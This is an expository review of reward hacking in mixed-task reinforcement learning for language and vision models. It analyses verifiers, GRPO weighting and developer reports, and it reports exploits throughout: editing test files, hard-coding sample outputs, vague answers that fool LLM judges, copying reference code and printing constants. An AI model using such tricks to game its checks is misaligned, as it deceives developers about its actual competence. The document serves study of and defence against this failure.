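# Reward hacking when reinforcement learning mixes tasks and reward sources

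## Reward sources, mixed training and the meaning of reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model in training raises its reward without doing the intended task any better, or while doing it worse. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a program or a second model, called the verifier, scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Models that read or draw images are trained the same way. The score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the true objective, which is what the designers want.

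Developers used to run this loop mostly on one kind of task at a time, but many now mix tasks. In *OneThinker*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model on about 600,000 image and video samples, covering question answering, captioning, and locating, tracking and outlining objects, with different scoring rules for different tasks. In a mixture like that, training may mostly improve the score that is easiest to raise, and a trick that raises the score on one task may turn up on another.

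### Where the rewards come from

The simplest source of reward is an exact checker. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a response a reward of 1 if it contains the correct final answer to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker usually runs unit tests. These scores are called verifiable rewards. They are reliable for what they check, but that can be quite limited. A lucky guess and a sound derivation get the same reward if they end in the same number. With code, the model can sometimes also gain access to the checker itself. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a study of training with both checkers and human demonstrations, includes an arithmetic task in which the model writes a solution file and a test file checks it. The paper reports that when the test result was the only reward, the model abandoned the arithmetic and edited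 the test file.

Visual tasks with a known answer have their own checkers. The usual score for locating an object is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. For reading text in a picture, Feng and colleagues use the word error rate. The typical weakness of these checkers is the answer key. In *OneThinker*, another company's model, Seed1.5-VL, supplied the boxes and points for the outlining task, so the reward measures agreement with that model. For video, the program that turns boxes and points into an outline was too slow to run on every response, so Feng and colleagues left the outline out of the reward.

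Other rewards score how an output looks. A program may compare the pixels of a generated drawing with those of a target picture or, when there is no target, a learned model may rate how well an image fits its prompt. In both cases, an output can score well because of its surface features. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives high-contrast image artefacts as an example.

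A learned preference model is trained on pairs of responses that people have compared, and predicts which of two responses people would prefer. People tend to prefer responses that are long, authoritative in tone and tidily formatted, and Wang and colleagues describe models that learn to supply these features in place of substance. The Chinese developer StepFun evidently expected a similar problem. According to its *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), it used penalties alongside the preference score for fabricated references, unjustified certainty and replies in the wrong language.

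The last source is a language model acting as judge. *MedGRPO* (2025), a method for training on medical video, uses one to help score captions. Unlike string matching, a judge can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format, but it can also be too lenient. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes mixed training of software and tool-using agents in which a judge penalised invalid tool calls too lightly, contributing to repeated reward collapses.

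The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. StepFun uses a large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to compare answers with a reference answer, and classifies the resulting reward as verifiable. The reference answer constrains this judge, but the judge's errors still affect the reward.

The literature uses "perceptual" and related terms in two senses. StepFun's "perception rewards" are box overlap (IoU) and the distance between points, which check a visual task against a known answer. In work on image generation, "perceptual" usually refers to how similar two pictures look. The first kind is a perception-task reward and belongs with the verifiable rewards, while a perceptual reward scores appearance. The difference matters for hacking because a model cannot get a high IoU against an accurate label without putting the box in roughly the right place, but a picture can score well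 on appearance and still show the wrong thing.

### What counts as hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. A policy, written π, is a model's rule for behaving; for a language model it is the set of probabilities with which it produces each response. J(π) is the average reward that the policy earns. Two reward functions, 1 and 2, form a hackable pair if there are two policies π and π′ such that

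J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If reward 1 is the proxy and reward 2 is the true reward, moving from π to π′ improves the score but makes the behaviour worse.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when cleaned. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. This reversal makes the pair of reward functions hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal, even though the proxy still gives no reward for the kitchen. An incomplete reward can therefore be safe, but small changes can make it unsafe. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for every room causes no reversal. If the kitchen's value rises to 3, the same proxy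 does cause one, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen alone but is worth less to the owner.

The definition is very strict, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also notes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, two rewards can be unhackable only when one of them is constant. Almost any practical reward is therefore hackable, so calling a reward hackable predicts little about a given training run. To show that training actually moved the model along such a reversal, an experiment must measure each policy with both the proxy reward and a reference check, which is a stronger or independent evaluation of the same responses.

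Empirical papers often use a looser definition of reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that exploit a faulty reward "without improving task performance". This includes cases where true performance stays flat, which the formal definition does not count as a reversal. The looser definition is more useful for training, where a model whose reward keeps rising without any gain in performance is already a failure. *Right in the Right Way* uses a third measure, the gap between the training reward and a "gold" reward from running the solution against an untouched copy of the tests. This gap can be computed from a single model. It can also be positive before any training because the verifier is lenient, so a gap that grows during training is better evidence of hacking than a gap alone.

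Errors in a verifier do not by themselves produce hacking. If a checker randomly accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, a model that answers correctly a share p of the time earns an average reward of b + (a − b)p. As long as a exceeds b, the model can raise that reward only by raising p. The errors make reward rise more slowly with p, so training takes longer, but it leads to the same result. This agrees with results by Rad and colleagues, summarised in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026). A different checker might accept every wrong answer that ends in a certain phrase. If 10% of wrong answers end that way at first, its initial error rate matches that of a checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers at random, but a model can learn to earn more reward by adding the phrase to wrong answers.

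Training on one task can also make a model worse at another without any reward hacking. Visual training, for example, might lower a model's mathematics accuracy from 60% to 50% while the mathematics checker stays accurate and the visual scores reflect real improvement. A better verifier would not help, because neither task's reward favored bad work.

Reward hacking is harder to identify when several scores apply to the same response. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a choice between a behaviour that always earns an easy reward, such as brevity, and one that pursues the correct answer and sometimes fails. When no response can earn both rewards, a drift towards brevity is hacking only if the value of correctness, multiplied by the success rate of honest attempts, exceeds the value of brevity. If correctness is worth 0.9, brevity 0.1 and the success rate is 0.9,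 the drift is hacking, because 0.81 exceeds 0.1. If the values are 0.6 and 0.4 and the success rate is 0.5, the designers' own values favour short answers, because 0.30 is less than 0.40. The same training curve could therefore show a failure or a success, depending on how much the designers value correctness relative to brevity, which often nobody has written down.

### How GRPO turns scores into training weight

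Much of the work on mixed training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. Older methods train a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. That network is typically as large as the model itself, as DeepSeek notes in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and GRPO does without it. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of response i is

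Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with a larger advantage in either direction having a stronger effect. The example here uses four responses to a mathematics problem, one of them correct, and four drawings that a program has scored for similarity to a target. "Dr. GRPO" in the table is a variant that skips the division.

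| Reward | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Dr. GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| Image similarity | 0.80, 0.82, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.805 | 0.011 | −0.45, +1.34, +0.45, −1.34 | −0.005, +0.015, +0.005, −0.015 |

The best drawing scores 0.015 above its group's average and receives an advantage of 1.34. The only right answer scores 0.75 above its group's average and receives 1.73. If the best drawing differs only in having a slightly smoother background, training reinforces smooth backgrounds with more than three quarters of the weight it gives to being right. This happens because dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the squared advantages in a group of four add up to four, however small the differences in score. The exception is when all the scores are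 equal, in which case every advantage is zero.

Scaling down the image reward does not help either. Multiplying all four similarity scores by 0.1 shrinks their standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator.

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", for a different reason. They were training on mathematics alone and objected that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always answered correctly or nearly always answered incorrectly, where the standard deviation is small. They also removed a division by response length, which had favoured long wrong answers. The effect of dividing by the standard deviation grows with group size. A single accepted response among G has a GRPO advantage of √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for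 four responses, 2.65 for eight and 7.9 for sixty-four. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), dropping the division reduces the advantage by nearly a factor of three for groups of eight and by up to a factor of ten for groups of 64 to 128. On a very hard prompt, the only accepted response may well be an exploit, and GRPO will reinforce it as strongly as a legitimate success.

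*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO for rewards of 0 or 1. With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the success rate p, while GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p, whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Under GRPO, a small gain in success rate therefore counts about five times as much at 1% as at 50%. Prompts of medium difficulty still produce the largest updates under both methods, but by a smaller margin under GRPO because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

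Without the division, the best drawing in the table has one fiftieth of the weight of the right answer. That removes the inflated visual difference, but it would also remove a real improvement of the same size. Feng and colleagues object to Dr. GRPO because, in a mixture, sparse right-or-wrong rewards dominate, and tasks whose scores vary within a narrow range, such as locating objects, get too little training. In *OpenVLThinkerV2*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also object that tasks with high-variance rewards dominate.

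Several methods are compromises. Feng and colleagues divide by a running standard deviation of rewards pooled across all of a task's prompts, instead of one for each prompt. If the standard deviation for drawings is 0.1, the best drawing in the example gets an advantage of 0.15, which seems to reflect more fairly how little it stands out. *GoLongRL* (2026), on training with long documents, argues that the variation within each prompt's group is the right quantity, because pooling also counts the differences between easy and hard prompts. Hu and colleagues replace the scores with ranks fitted to a bell curve. *MedGRPO* rescales each reward around its median for the dataset, so that a typical result gets the same reward on a hard dataset, where the median is 0.12, as on an easy one, where it is about 0.5.

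All of these methods set how much weight a difference in score gets, but they don't test whether a higher score reflects better work. A well-balanced mixture can therefore still contain a reward that favors the wrong behavior. Not every developer faces the problem in this form. StepFun used the older approach with a second network, so the arithmetic above does not apply directly.

### Task mixtures and combined rewards

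The example had two groups, one for each task. This is a task mixture, in which each prompt belongs to one task and is scored with that task's reward. The drawings' scores don't enter the mathematics group's average, so a good drawing can never make a wrong answer look better than a right one. The tasks affect each other only through the model's parameters, which every update changes.

With combined rewards, training merges several scores for the same response into one. A high score on one measure can then offset a low score on another, so the way the scores are merged matters a great deal. Suppose the two rows of the table describe the same four programs, each of which answers a question and draws a chart. The first program answers correctly and has a similarity of 0.80, while the second answers incorrectly and has a similarity of 0.82.

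Adding the two scores and then applying GRPO to the sums gives advantages of +1.73, −0.55, −0.57 and −0.62, and the visual differences stay negligible. Standardising each score separately before adding gives +1.28, +0.76, −0.13 and −1.92. Training then makes the second program more likely, even though it is wrong, because of a 0.015 lead in appearance.

A good reason to standardise rewards separately is that adding them first erases distinctions. *GDPO* (2026), which proposes a method of this kind, gives an example with two right-or-wrong scores: a response that passes only the first gets the same total as one that passes only the second. In its experiments, ordinary GRPO collapsed on a mathematics task and the separate version did not. However, Li and colleagues tested another method that standardises each reward separately and found that it sacrificed correctness much as plain addition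 did. They also prove, for a simplified model, that treating the scores equally favours whichever is easier to earn. The two findings can both be true, since much depends on which rewards are combined.

Results about one arrangement do not automatically hold for the other. Under GRPO, scaling down one task's reward has no effect in a mixture of tasks, as the example showed, but scaling down one score changes the outcome when scores are added before standardising. The proof by Li and colleagues concerns scores that compete within one group of responses, so it does not directly predict what happens when tasks have separate groups. An experiment in which an exploit spreads from one task to another is evidence about shared parameters, but it does not show how to weight two scores for the same response.

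Actual systems often both mix tasks and sum several rewards within a task. In *OneThinker*, Feng and colleagues train on a mixture of tasks, and in every task they add a reward for correct formatting to the reward for accuracy. For outlining objects, the accuracy reward is itself a sum of three or four terms. When such a model starts to produce well-formatted wrong answers, the cause may be the summed reward for that task or something the model learned on another task, and the overall reward curve doesn't show which.

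## What developers report from training on many tasks at once

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), describes a mixed training run that went wrong. The two models answer questions about images and video. Their reinforcement learning covered science problems, charts, reading text, locating objects, video, long documents and operating on-screen interfaces. The developers used pilot runs to decide each domain's share of the data, then trained on all the domains together with GRPO.

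### A weak verifier in one part of the mixture

In the run that failed, the developers had carefully tuned the verifier for science problems but not the verifiers for two leftover categories, single-image questions and multi-image questions. On the single-image questions, the model adjusted its outputs in ways that raised the reward without improving accuracy. On the multi-image questions, it learned shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the verifier. After step 150, the science reward stopped growing and the overall benchmark score declined. Scores fell sharply on three science-related benchmarks: MMMU (university-level questions with images), MathVista (mathematics with pictures) and AI2D (science diagrams).

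The developers call the single-image problem "reward noise" and only the multi-image problem "reward hacking". Both are reward hacking in the sense used here. "Noise" is slightly misleading because the model in the single-image case had found changes that reliably raised its reward.

The science reward levelled off while scores on the science benchmarks fell. Reward also levels off when learning ends normally, so anyone watching only the reward could have missed the decline.

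The developers conclude from this run that any weak verifier can make all of training collapse, and they blame the multi-image verifier for a collapse "across all domains". The evidence supports a weaker claim. Their caption to the curves mentions a stall and several declines, but no collapse in every domain. Two verifiers were weak at the same time, so the run cannot separate their effects. The developers also do not report repeating the run or doing a matching run with the two verifiers repaired.

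A matching run would matter a lot here because *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* lists several other causes of training collapse, including poor example responses in the stage before reinforcement learning and a bonus for varied output, which led to garbled text. The developers also concede that minor changes in set-up could substantially alter how deeply the model reasoned.

The case shows that exploits can appear in a large mixed run and that performance on a well-checked task can fall in the same run, but not how the two are connected. The model may have carried its shortcuts over to science questions, or updates driven by worthless reward may have damaged something the science answers depended on. Comparing the science answers from before and after step 150 would help distinguish these explanations.

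The developers quote two exploits from pilot experiments in which a badly designed verifier failed only after more than 500 training iterations. Given a counting problem, the model answered "a correct number between 0 and 10". Given a relativity problem about speed, it answered "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some language-model judges gave these answers high rewards. If the reference answer is 7, "a correct number between 0 and 10" doesn't contradict it, so a judge that looks for agreement will find some. The judge should have checked whether the response gave a specific number. Because the exploits appeared so late, a pilot of 200 iterations would probably have missed the verifier's flaw.

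### Repairing the verifiers

The developers' main remedy was a separate verifier for each domain. They point out that "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a math problem but different answers when the task is to copy text from a picture. The table lists the main rules in their reward system.

| Domain | Reward rule |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Numbers must match within a tolerance; other answers need an exact match or a judge's approval |
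| Physics and chemistry | As for mathematics, but a judge decides when the answer has units |
| Charts | Numbers as for mathematics, except years; text needs an exact match or a judge's approval |
| Reading text | 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer string) |
| Locating objects | Share of boxes whose IoU exceeds a threshold |
| On-screen interfaces | Correct action and IoU for actions; IoU for locating; exact match or match in meaning for questions |
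| General image questions | Exact match first, then a judge if that fails |
| Long documents | A judge compares meanings |
| Video | Exact match, or a judge compares meanings |

Edit distance is the number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other, so a model that reads "2019" as "2018" scores 0.75 on a text-reading task. The same mistake should score 0 on a chart question. Years are presumably exempt from the tolerance because 2018 is within 0.05% of 2019.

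Most rows still contain a language-model judge, the kind of verifier that accepted "a correct number between 0 and 10". In the row for general image questions, the verifier tries an exact match first, but this doesn't protect against that answer, which fails the match and goes to the judge. Whether the judge rejects the answer depends on how well the developers have instructed the judge.

A second remedy addressed how the final answer was found. The developers had tried using a language model to extract it from each response. This worked for simple questions but became unreliable as the variety of tasks grew, especially when responses were repetitive or very long. They then required the model to put its final answer between two special markers, and the verifier compared only the text between them with the reference. They added new markers to the vocabulary because the usual LaTeX command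 for a boxed answer was hard to parse when the answer was a complicated function call, as in some interface tasks. A model can still put a vague phrase between the markers.

The developers also recommend unit tests for the verifiers. The tests for each domain target the kinds of answer the model tends to produce there, and the developers revise the reward rules based on the results. This should work well against known exploits, but nobody can write a test for a new exploit until it appears in training or somebody thinks of it.

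Changing the questions can help too. Zhipu AI turned multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank ones, since a random guess among four options earns the full reward a quarter of the time. The electronics company Xiaomi made a similar change for its image and video model to prevent reward hacking, according to the *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025).

Even an accurate check of the final answer can reward faulty reasoning. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* reports that the trained models sometimes reached correct answers through incorrect steps, and that rewarding the answer may reinforce those steps. According to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, StepFun's answer verifier is supposed to penalise such cases. This partly addresses the problem but makes verification harder, because the verifier has to follow an argument as well as compare two answers.

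### Favouring prompts of middle difficulty

In one of Zhipu AI's pilot experiments, the model reached more than 90% accuracy on over half of the prompts after just 200 training steps. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a prompt when its responses are all correct or all incorrect. Generating responses takes up most of the training time, and much of that time was therefore wasted.

The developers call their solution Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum Sampling. Before training, they sort all prompts into tiers from very easy to very hard, using human ratings and the success rates of several existing models. During training, they record how often the current model succeeds in each tier and keep adjusting the proportions so that it trains on fewer prompts that are trivial or too hard for it. They also generate responses to more prompts than they need and keep the prompts whose responses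 are most evenly split between right and wrong. If 60% of prompts in the previous iteration had only right or only wrong responses, they would need 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as many prompts. They smooth this multiplier over several iterations before using it.

They introduced this method for efficiency, but it may also affect hacking. *Kevin* (2025), on training a model to write fast programs for graphics processors, reports frequent hacking by a small model for which the task was too hard. The model copied the slow reference program it was supposed to replace, or wrapped it in error-handling code. When no honest attempt worked, the copies were probably the only responses with a positive reward, so GRPO reinforced them heavily. Leaving out prompts that are far too hard removes some of these cases, but it won't prevent all hacking. A stronger model in the same project still hacked by optimising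 the simple operations and leaving alone the compute-heavy ones that were worth optimising.

A count in *X-Coder* (2026), on competitive programming, fits this picture. The developers read 700 programs written by their trained model, four for each of 175 problems. Sixty contained a hacking pattern, and in 56 of those the model had written the sample inputs and outputs from the problem statement directly into the code. Of the sixty, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct general solution. Those 59 made up 44% of the 134 programs that failed. The model seems to have hacked mostly when it had no solution. The programs came from a finished model on a single kind of task, so the count doesn't show how mixing tasks affects hacking. But it does provide a hack rate with a stated definition, and a similar figure would have made the Zhipu AI case much easier to assess.

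Middle-difficulty sampling can favour prompts on which the model exploits the verifier, because the verifier determines which responses count as successes and therefore which prompts appear to be of middle difficulty. Suppose the model cannot solve a problem, but the verifier wrongly accepts half of its attempts. The success rate is then 50%, and the sampler will favour that prompt over one that the model actually solves 95% of the time. Offline ratings by people reduce this risk, but the sampling weights during training still depend on the verifier.

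StepFun's filter depends on the verifier in the same way. Before training, StepFun generated 24 responses to each prompt and kept only the prompts on which the verifier accepted some responses and rejected others. As a precaution, it had first used GPT-OSS-120B to check each prompt four times and discarded any prompt on which the checks disagreed. This removes prompts on which the judge is inconsistent, but not those on which it makes the same mistake every time.

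### Interference between tasks

Xiaomi's developers also trained one model on many tasks at once, including mathematics, counting, locating objects and finding moments in a video. They found it difficult to match the results of training on each task separately. They mainly suspect a conflict over response length, because reasoning tasks rewarded longer responses as training went on, while locating and counting rewarded shorter ones. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* lists differences in difficulty and "the risk of reward hacking" as other possible causes, but gives no example of hacking. The developers were still investigating when they wrote the report.

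Xiaomi's benchmark scores changed unevenly after reinforcement learning. The score for finding the right moment in a video rose from 38.5 to 50.0, and a counting score rose from 87.0 to 90.4. On Video-MMMU, which tests what a model learns from educational videos, the score fell from 53.1 to 43.3. The fall could reflect a habit of shorter answers, an exploit or something else, and the scores alone aren't enough to identify the cause. Xiaomi scaled all rewards to between 0 and 1, but this does little to balance tasks under GRPO.

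StepFun saw the same split in response length. In the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, responses grew longer on reasoning tasks and shorter on perception tasks, leaving the average near where it started. The reward was still rising after 600 iterations, and results on StepFun's benchmarks for reasoning, recognition, reading text and locating objects improved along with it. Tasks can evidently improve together even when their response lengths move in opposite directions. Xiaomi's suspicion that each task would have improved more by itself could still be right, because StepFun's curves don't include separately trained models.

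Zhipu AI compared reinforcement learning on four separate domains (science problems, text and charts, locating objects, and interface tasks) with reinforcement learning on all four together, starting each run from the same version of its smaller model. Each single-domain run used as many samples from its domain as the mixed run did. The mixed run did better than every single-domain run on science, on text and charts, and on general image questions, which none of the runs had trained on. It had no such advantage on locating objects or interface tasks. The result for general image questions is a little hard to interpret because the mixed run had more training in total.

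Both Xiaomi and Zhipu AI had trouble using mixed training to improve how well their models locate objects. Since a reward based on box overlap is hard to game, interference between tasks seems a more likely cause than reward hacking, at least on that task.

The same developers found that mixing tasks helped in three areas out of five, but that a mixed run with two weak verifiers failed. A natural explanation is that shared parameters spread whatever behavior the rewards reinforce, good or bad. Confirming this would require a test that changes only the quality of the verifiers.

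Z.ai's later report, *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), describes mostly positive results from joint training on more than 30 categories of task. Tasks interfered with each other less than they often do in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example responses. Narrow tasks that tend to oscillate when trained alone became more stable in the mixture. However, abilities that the mixture left out sometimes declined, especially those least like the trained tasks. The developers had been more reassuring in the 2025 report, where they wrote that performance on such untrained domains "can be preserved quite well". This kind of decline can happen without the model exploiting a verifier, since no verifier was scoring those abilities. The developers tentatively suggest that the model's capacity becomes concentrated on the tasks it practises.

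The later system also tags every sample with its source dataset so that the developers can track rewards and success rates for each source.

### Limiting preference rewards

DeepSeek worried mainly about learned rewards, because it had observed that models tend to hack them in large-scale training. It therefore used only rule-based rewards for the mathematics, coding and logic tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The last stage of reinforcement learning added general requests, and learned reward models scored the responses for helpfulness or safety. DeepSeek used these learned rewards only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps with them "may lead to reward hacking".

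DeepSeek had trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses, in which the preferred and rejected responses were of comparable length overall, to keep the model from learning to favour long answers. The evidence of hacking is a curve in which the reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, falls. DeepSeek attributes this to the policy exploiting biases in the helpfulness model.

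That may well be right, but the curve doesn't establish it, because a model could become more helpful in conversation while getting worse at competitive programming. To show hacking, DeepSeek would need a reference check on helpfulness, such as people's ratings of the same responses. In the same work, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, and in a test on a smaller model this slightly lowered the coding score. DeepSeek accepted that loss in exchange for readable output. In both cases coding got worse while the model was trained on another reward, and the difference is whether the developers believed that the reward reflected something they wanted.

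StepFun used the two kinds of reward in separate stages. It trained for 600 iterations on verifiable rewards, then for 300 on preference rewards with prompts that have no checkable answer. The strictest of the penalties it added to the preference score sets the whole reward to zero if a response contains a single invented citation or link. With an ordinary deduction, an impressive enough response could make up for the invention. The schedule keeps the preference model from influencing the first stage, but it leaves the second stage without an exact checker to keep the model's reasoning from degrading.

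Xiaomi instead used both kinds of reward in a single run, with a program that sent each response to the reward function for its task. As a precaution, it trained the preference models on the same prompts it later used for reinforcement learning, so that they would score responses to familiar questions. But the responses still change during training, and an exploit is likely to be unlike any response the preference model has seen. The three developers' models differ in size, data and training algorithm, so their results can't show which schedule leads to the least hacking.

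## Mathematical models of why the easier reward wins

Developers' training runs change many things at once, so it is hard to tell why a language model stopped pursuing the harder goal. A mathematical model can isolate one cause, though it leaves out most of what a language model does.

The older theory deals with a single imperfect reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a proxy reward model on its labels and optimised a language model's responses against the proxy. The gold-standard score rose at first and later fell, which they called over-optimisation. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the early rise grows with the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the original one.

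In that experiment the proxy was an imperfect copy of the gold standard. Li and colleagues show that a similar rise and fall can happen when both rewards are accurate and the problem comes from adding them together.

### Two rewards and three actions

One mathematical model has a single prompt, two rewards that are each 0 or 1, and three actions that represent kinds of response. The primary reward is for what the designers mainly care about, such as a correct answer, and is hard to earn. The auxiliary reward is for something easy, such as brevity. The primary-favouring action might be a full attempt at the problem, and the auxiliary-favouring action might be a short guess. The null action earns neither reward.

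Two parameters describe the outcomes. The compatibility η (eta) is the chance that a response earns both rewards, and is the same for a guess and a full attempt. The primary success rate ρ (rho) is the chance that a full attempt earns the primary reward when it does not earn both.

| Action | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Auxiliary-favouring | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
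| Primary-favouring | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Li and colleagues work through the case η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9. If training adds the two rewards, the guess earns 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.10 on average. The full attempt earns both rewards 10% of the time and the primary reward alone 81% of the time, for an average of 0.1 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.01. So the guess earns more, although it is right only 10% of the time and the full attempt is right 91% of the time.

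Suppose the designers' true objective weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1. The guess is then worth 0.19 and the full attempt 0.829. The guess therefore scores 0.639 lower on the true objective, even though its summed reward is 0.09 higher.

This meets the earlier condition for hacking, since ρ times the true weight of the primary reward is 0.81, which exceeds the auxiliary reward's true weight of 0.1. The condition doesn't depend on compatibility because both actions earn the two rewards together equally often. If the designers care only about correctness, any ρ above zero meets the condition.

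### Why the guess takes over

The theorem covers every symmetric rule for combining the rewards, meaning one that gives the same credit for either reward alone, as long as it gives more credit for one reward than for none and at least as much for both as for one. Li and colleagues prove that under any such rule, if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average dynamics drive the probability of the auxiliary-favouring action to 1, whatever the starting probabilities. In the average dynamics, each update is the expected update over all the groups of responses the policy might produce.

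The proof first compares the two useful actions, the guess and the full attempt, using a single coin toss to decide whether each earns both rewards. If the coin comes up heads, they tie. If it comes up tails, the guess always earns one reward, while the full attempt earns one only with probability ρ. The guess therefore never earns less than the full attempt and sometimes earns more. Since a response's GRPO advantage cannot fall when its own reward rises, the guess has the highest average advantage under every policy.

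Advantages in a group add up to zero, so the guess always has a positive average advantage and the null action a negative one. Training therefore eliminates the null action, leaving two actions, and the guess scores above their average.

The full attempt can still become more likely at first. Li and colleagues start from a policy that chooses the null action 50% of the time, the guess 5% and the full attempt 45%. The average summed reward is 0.51, and both useful actions earn well above that. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average push on an action is proportional to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The push is 0.030 for the guess and 0.225 for the full attempt, mostly because the policy samples full attempts nine times as often. Once the policy stops choosing the null action, the average is much higher. With 10% guesses and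 90% full attempts, it is 1.02, and the pushes are +0.008 for the guess and −0.008 for the full attempt. The true value therefore rises and then falls. With groups of eight responses, GRPO needs 10,235 updates to raise the guess's probability to 99%, and Dr. GRPO needs 22,445.

The summed reward can also be treated as a faulty checker of honest work. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO with a checker that makes mistakes on both good and bad responses. Accuracy rises towards 1 if the checker accepts good responses at a higher rate than bad ones, and decays to 0 if it accepts bad ones at a higher rate. When no response can earn both rewards, the sum accepts every guess but only 90% of full attempts, so the model predicts that accuracy will decay to 0.

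Testing the rewards on the starting policy would give little warning of hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), study proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates their definition of hacking, which is that optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy. The summed reward and the true objective have a correlation of 0.90 across the responses of the starting policy above, yet training lowers the true value from 0.38 to 0.19. The correlation is high because only 5% of those responses are guesses, where the two measures disagree most.

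Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising the policy for moving away from the reference, more heavily when the correlation is weak. They measure the movement with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which grows much faster than the KL divergence when a rare behaviour becomes common. If an action goes from a probability of 5% to certainty, the KL divergence is 3.0 and the χ² divergence is 19. If it starts at one in a million, the KL divergence is about 14 and the χ² divergence is about a million. In their experiments, the χ² penalty often led to a higher true reward than the KL penalty.

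### Tests on mathematics and programming

Li and colleagues trained two open language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, for 500 steps on difficult mathematics problems or on programming. The primary reward was always for correctness. For mathematics, the auxiliary reward went to responses under 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) or to negative final answers, although the correct answer is negative in only about 5% of the problems. For programming, it went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds or in under 3 milliseconds. No correct program met the 3-millisecond limit.

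The table shows Qwen3-4B's pass@4, the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of four attempts. MO-GRPO standardises each reward separately before adding them. Li and colleagues propose gating as a remedy, which credits the auxiliary reward only when the response is correct.

| Auxiliary reward | Before training | Correctness only | Summed | MO-GRPO | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
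| Under 200 tokens | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.581 |
| Negative answer | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.632 |
| Under 60 ms | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.372 | 0.595 |
| Under 3 ms | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.123 | 0.585 |

The exploits were crude. When asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the smaller model gave a boxed "1" with no working, though the right answer is 4. When negative answers were rewarded, it wrote a sentence that looked like reasoning and ended it with a negative number. On programming tasks, it wrote programs that printed a constant without reading the input.

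For the larger model, the brevity result counts as hacking only in comparison with training on correctness alone, which achieved a pass@4 of 0.634. It is not hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the model's pass@4 rose from 0.076 to 0.220 while it learned to guess. The low starting score probably comes from the 512-token limit on responses. Untrained responses averaged 497 tokens, so many presumably ran out of room before reaching an answer, which made solving problems honestly look harder than it was.

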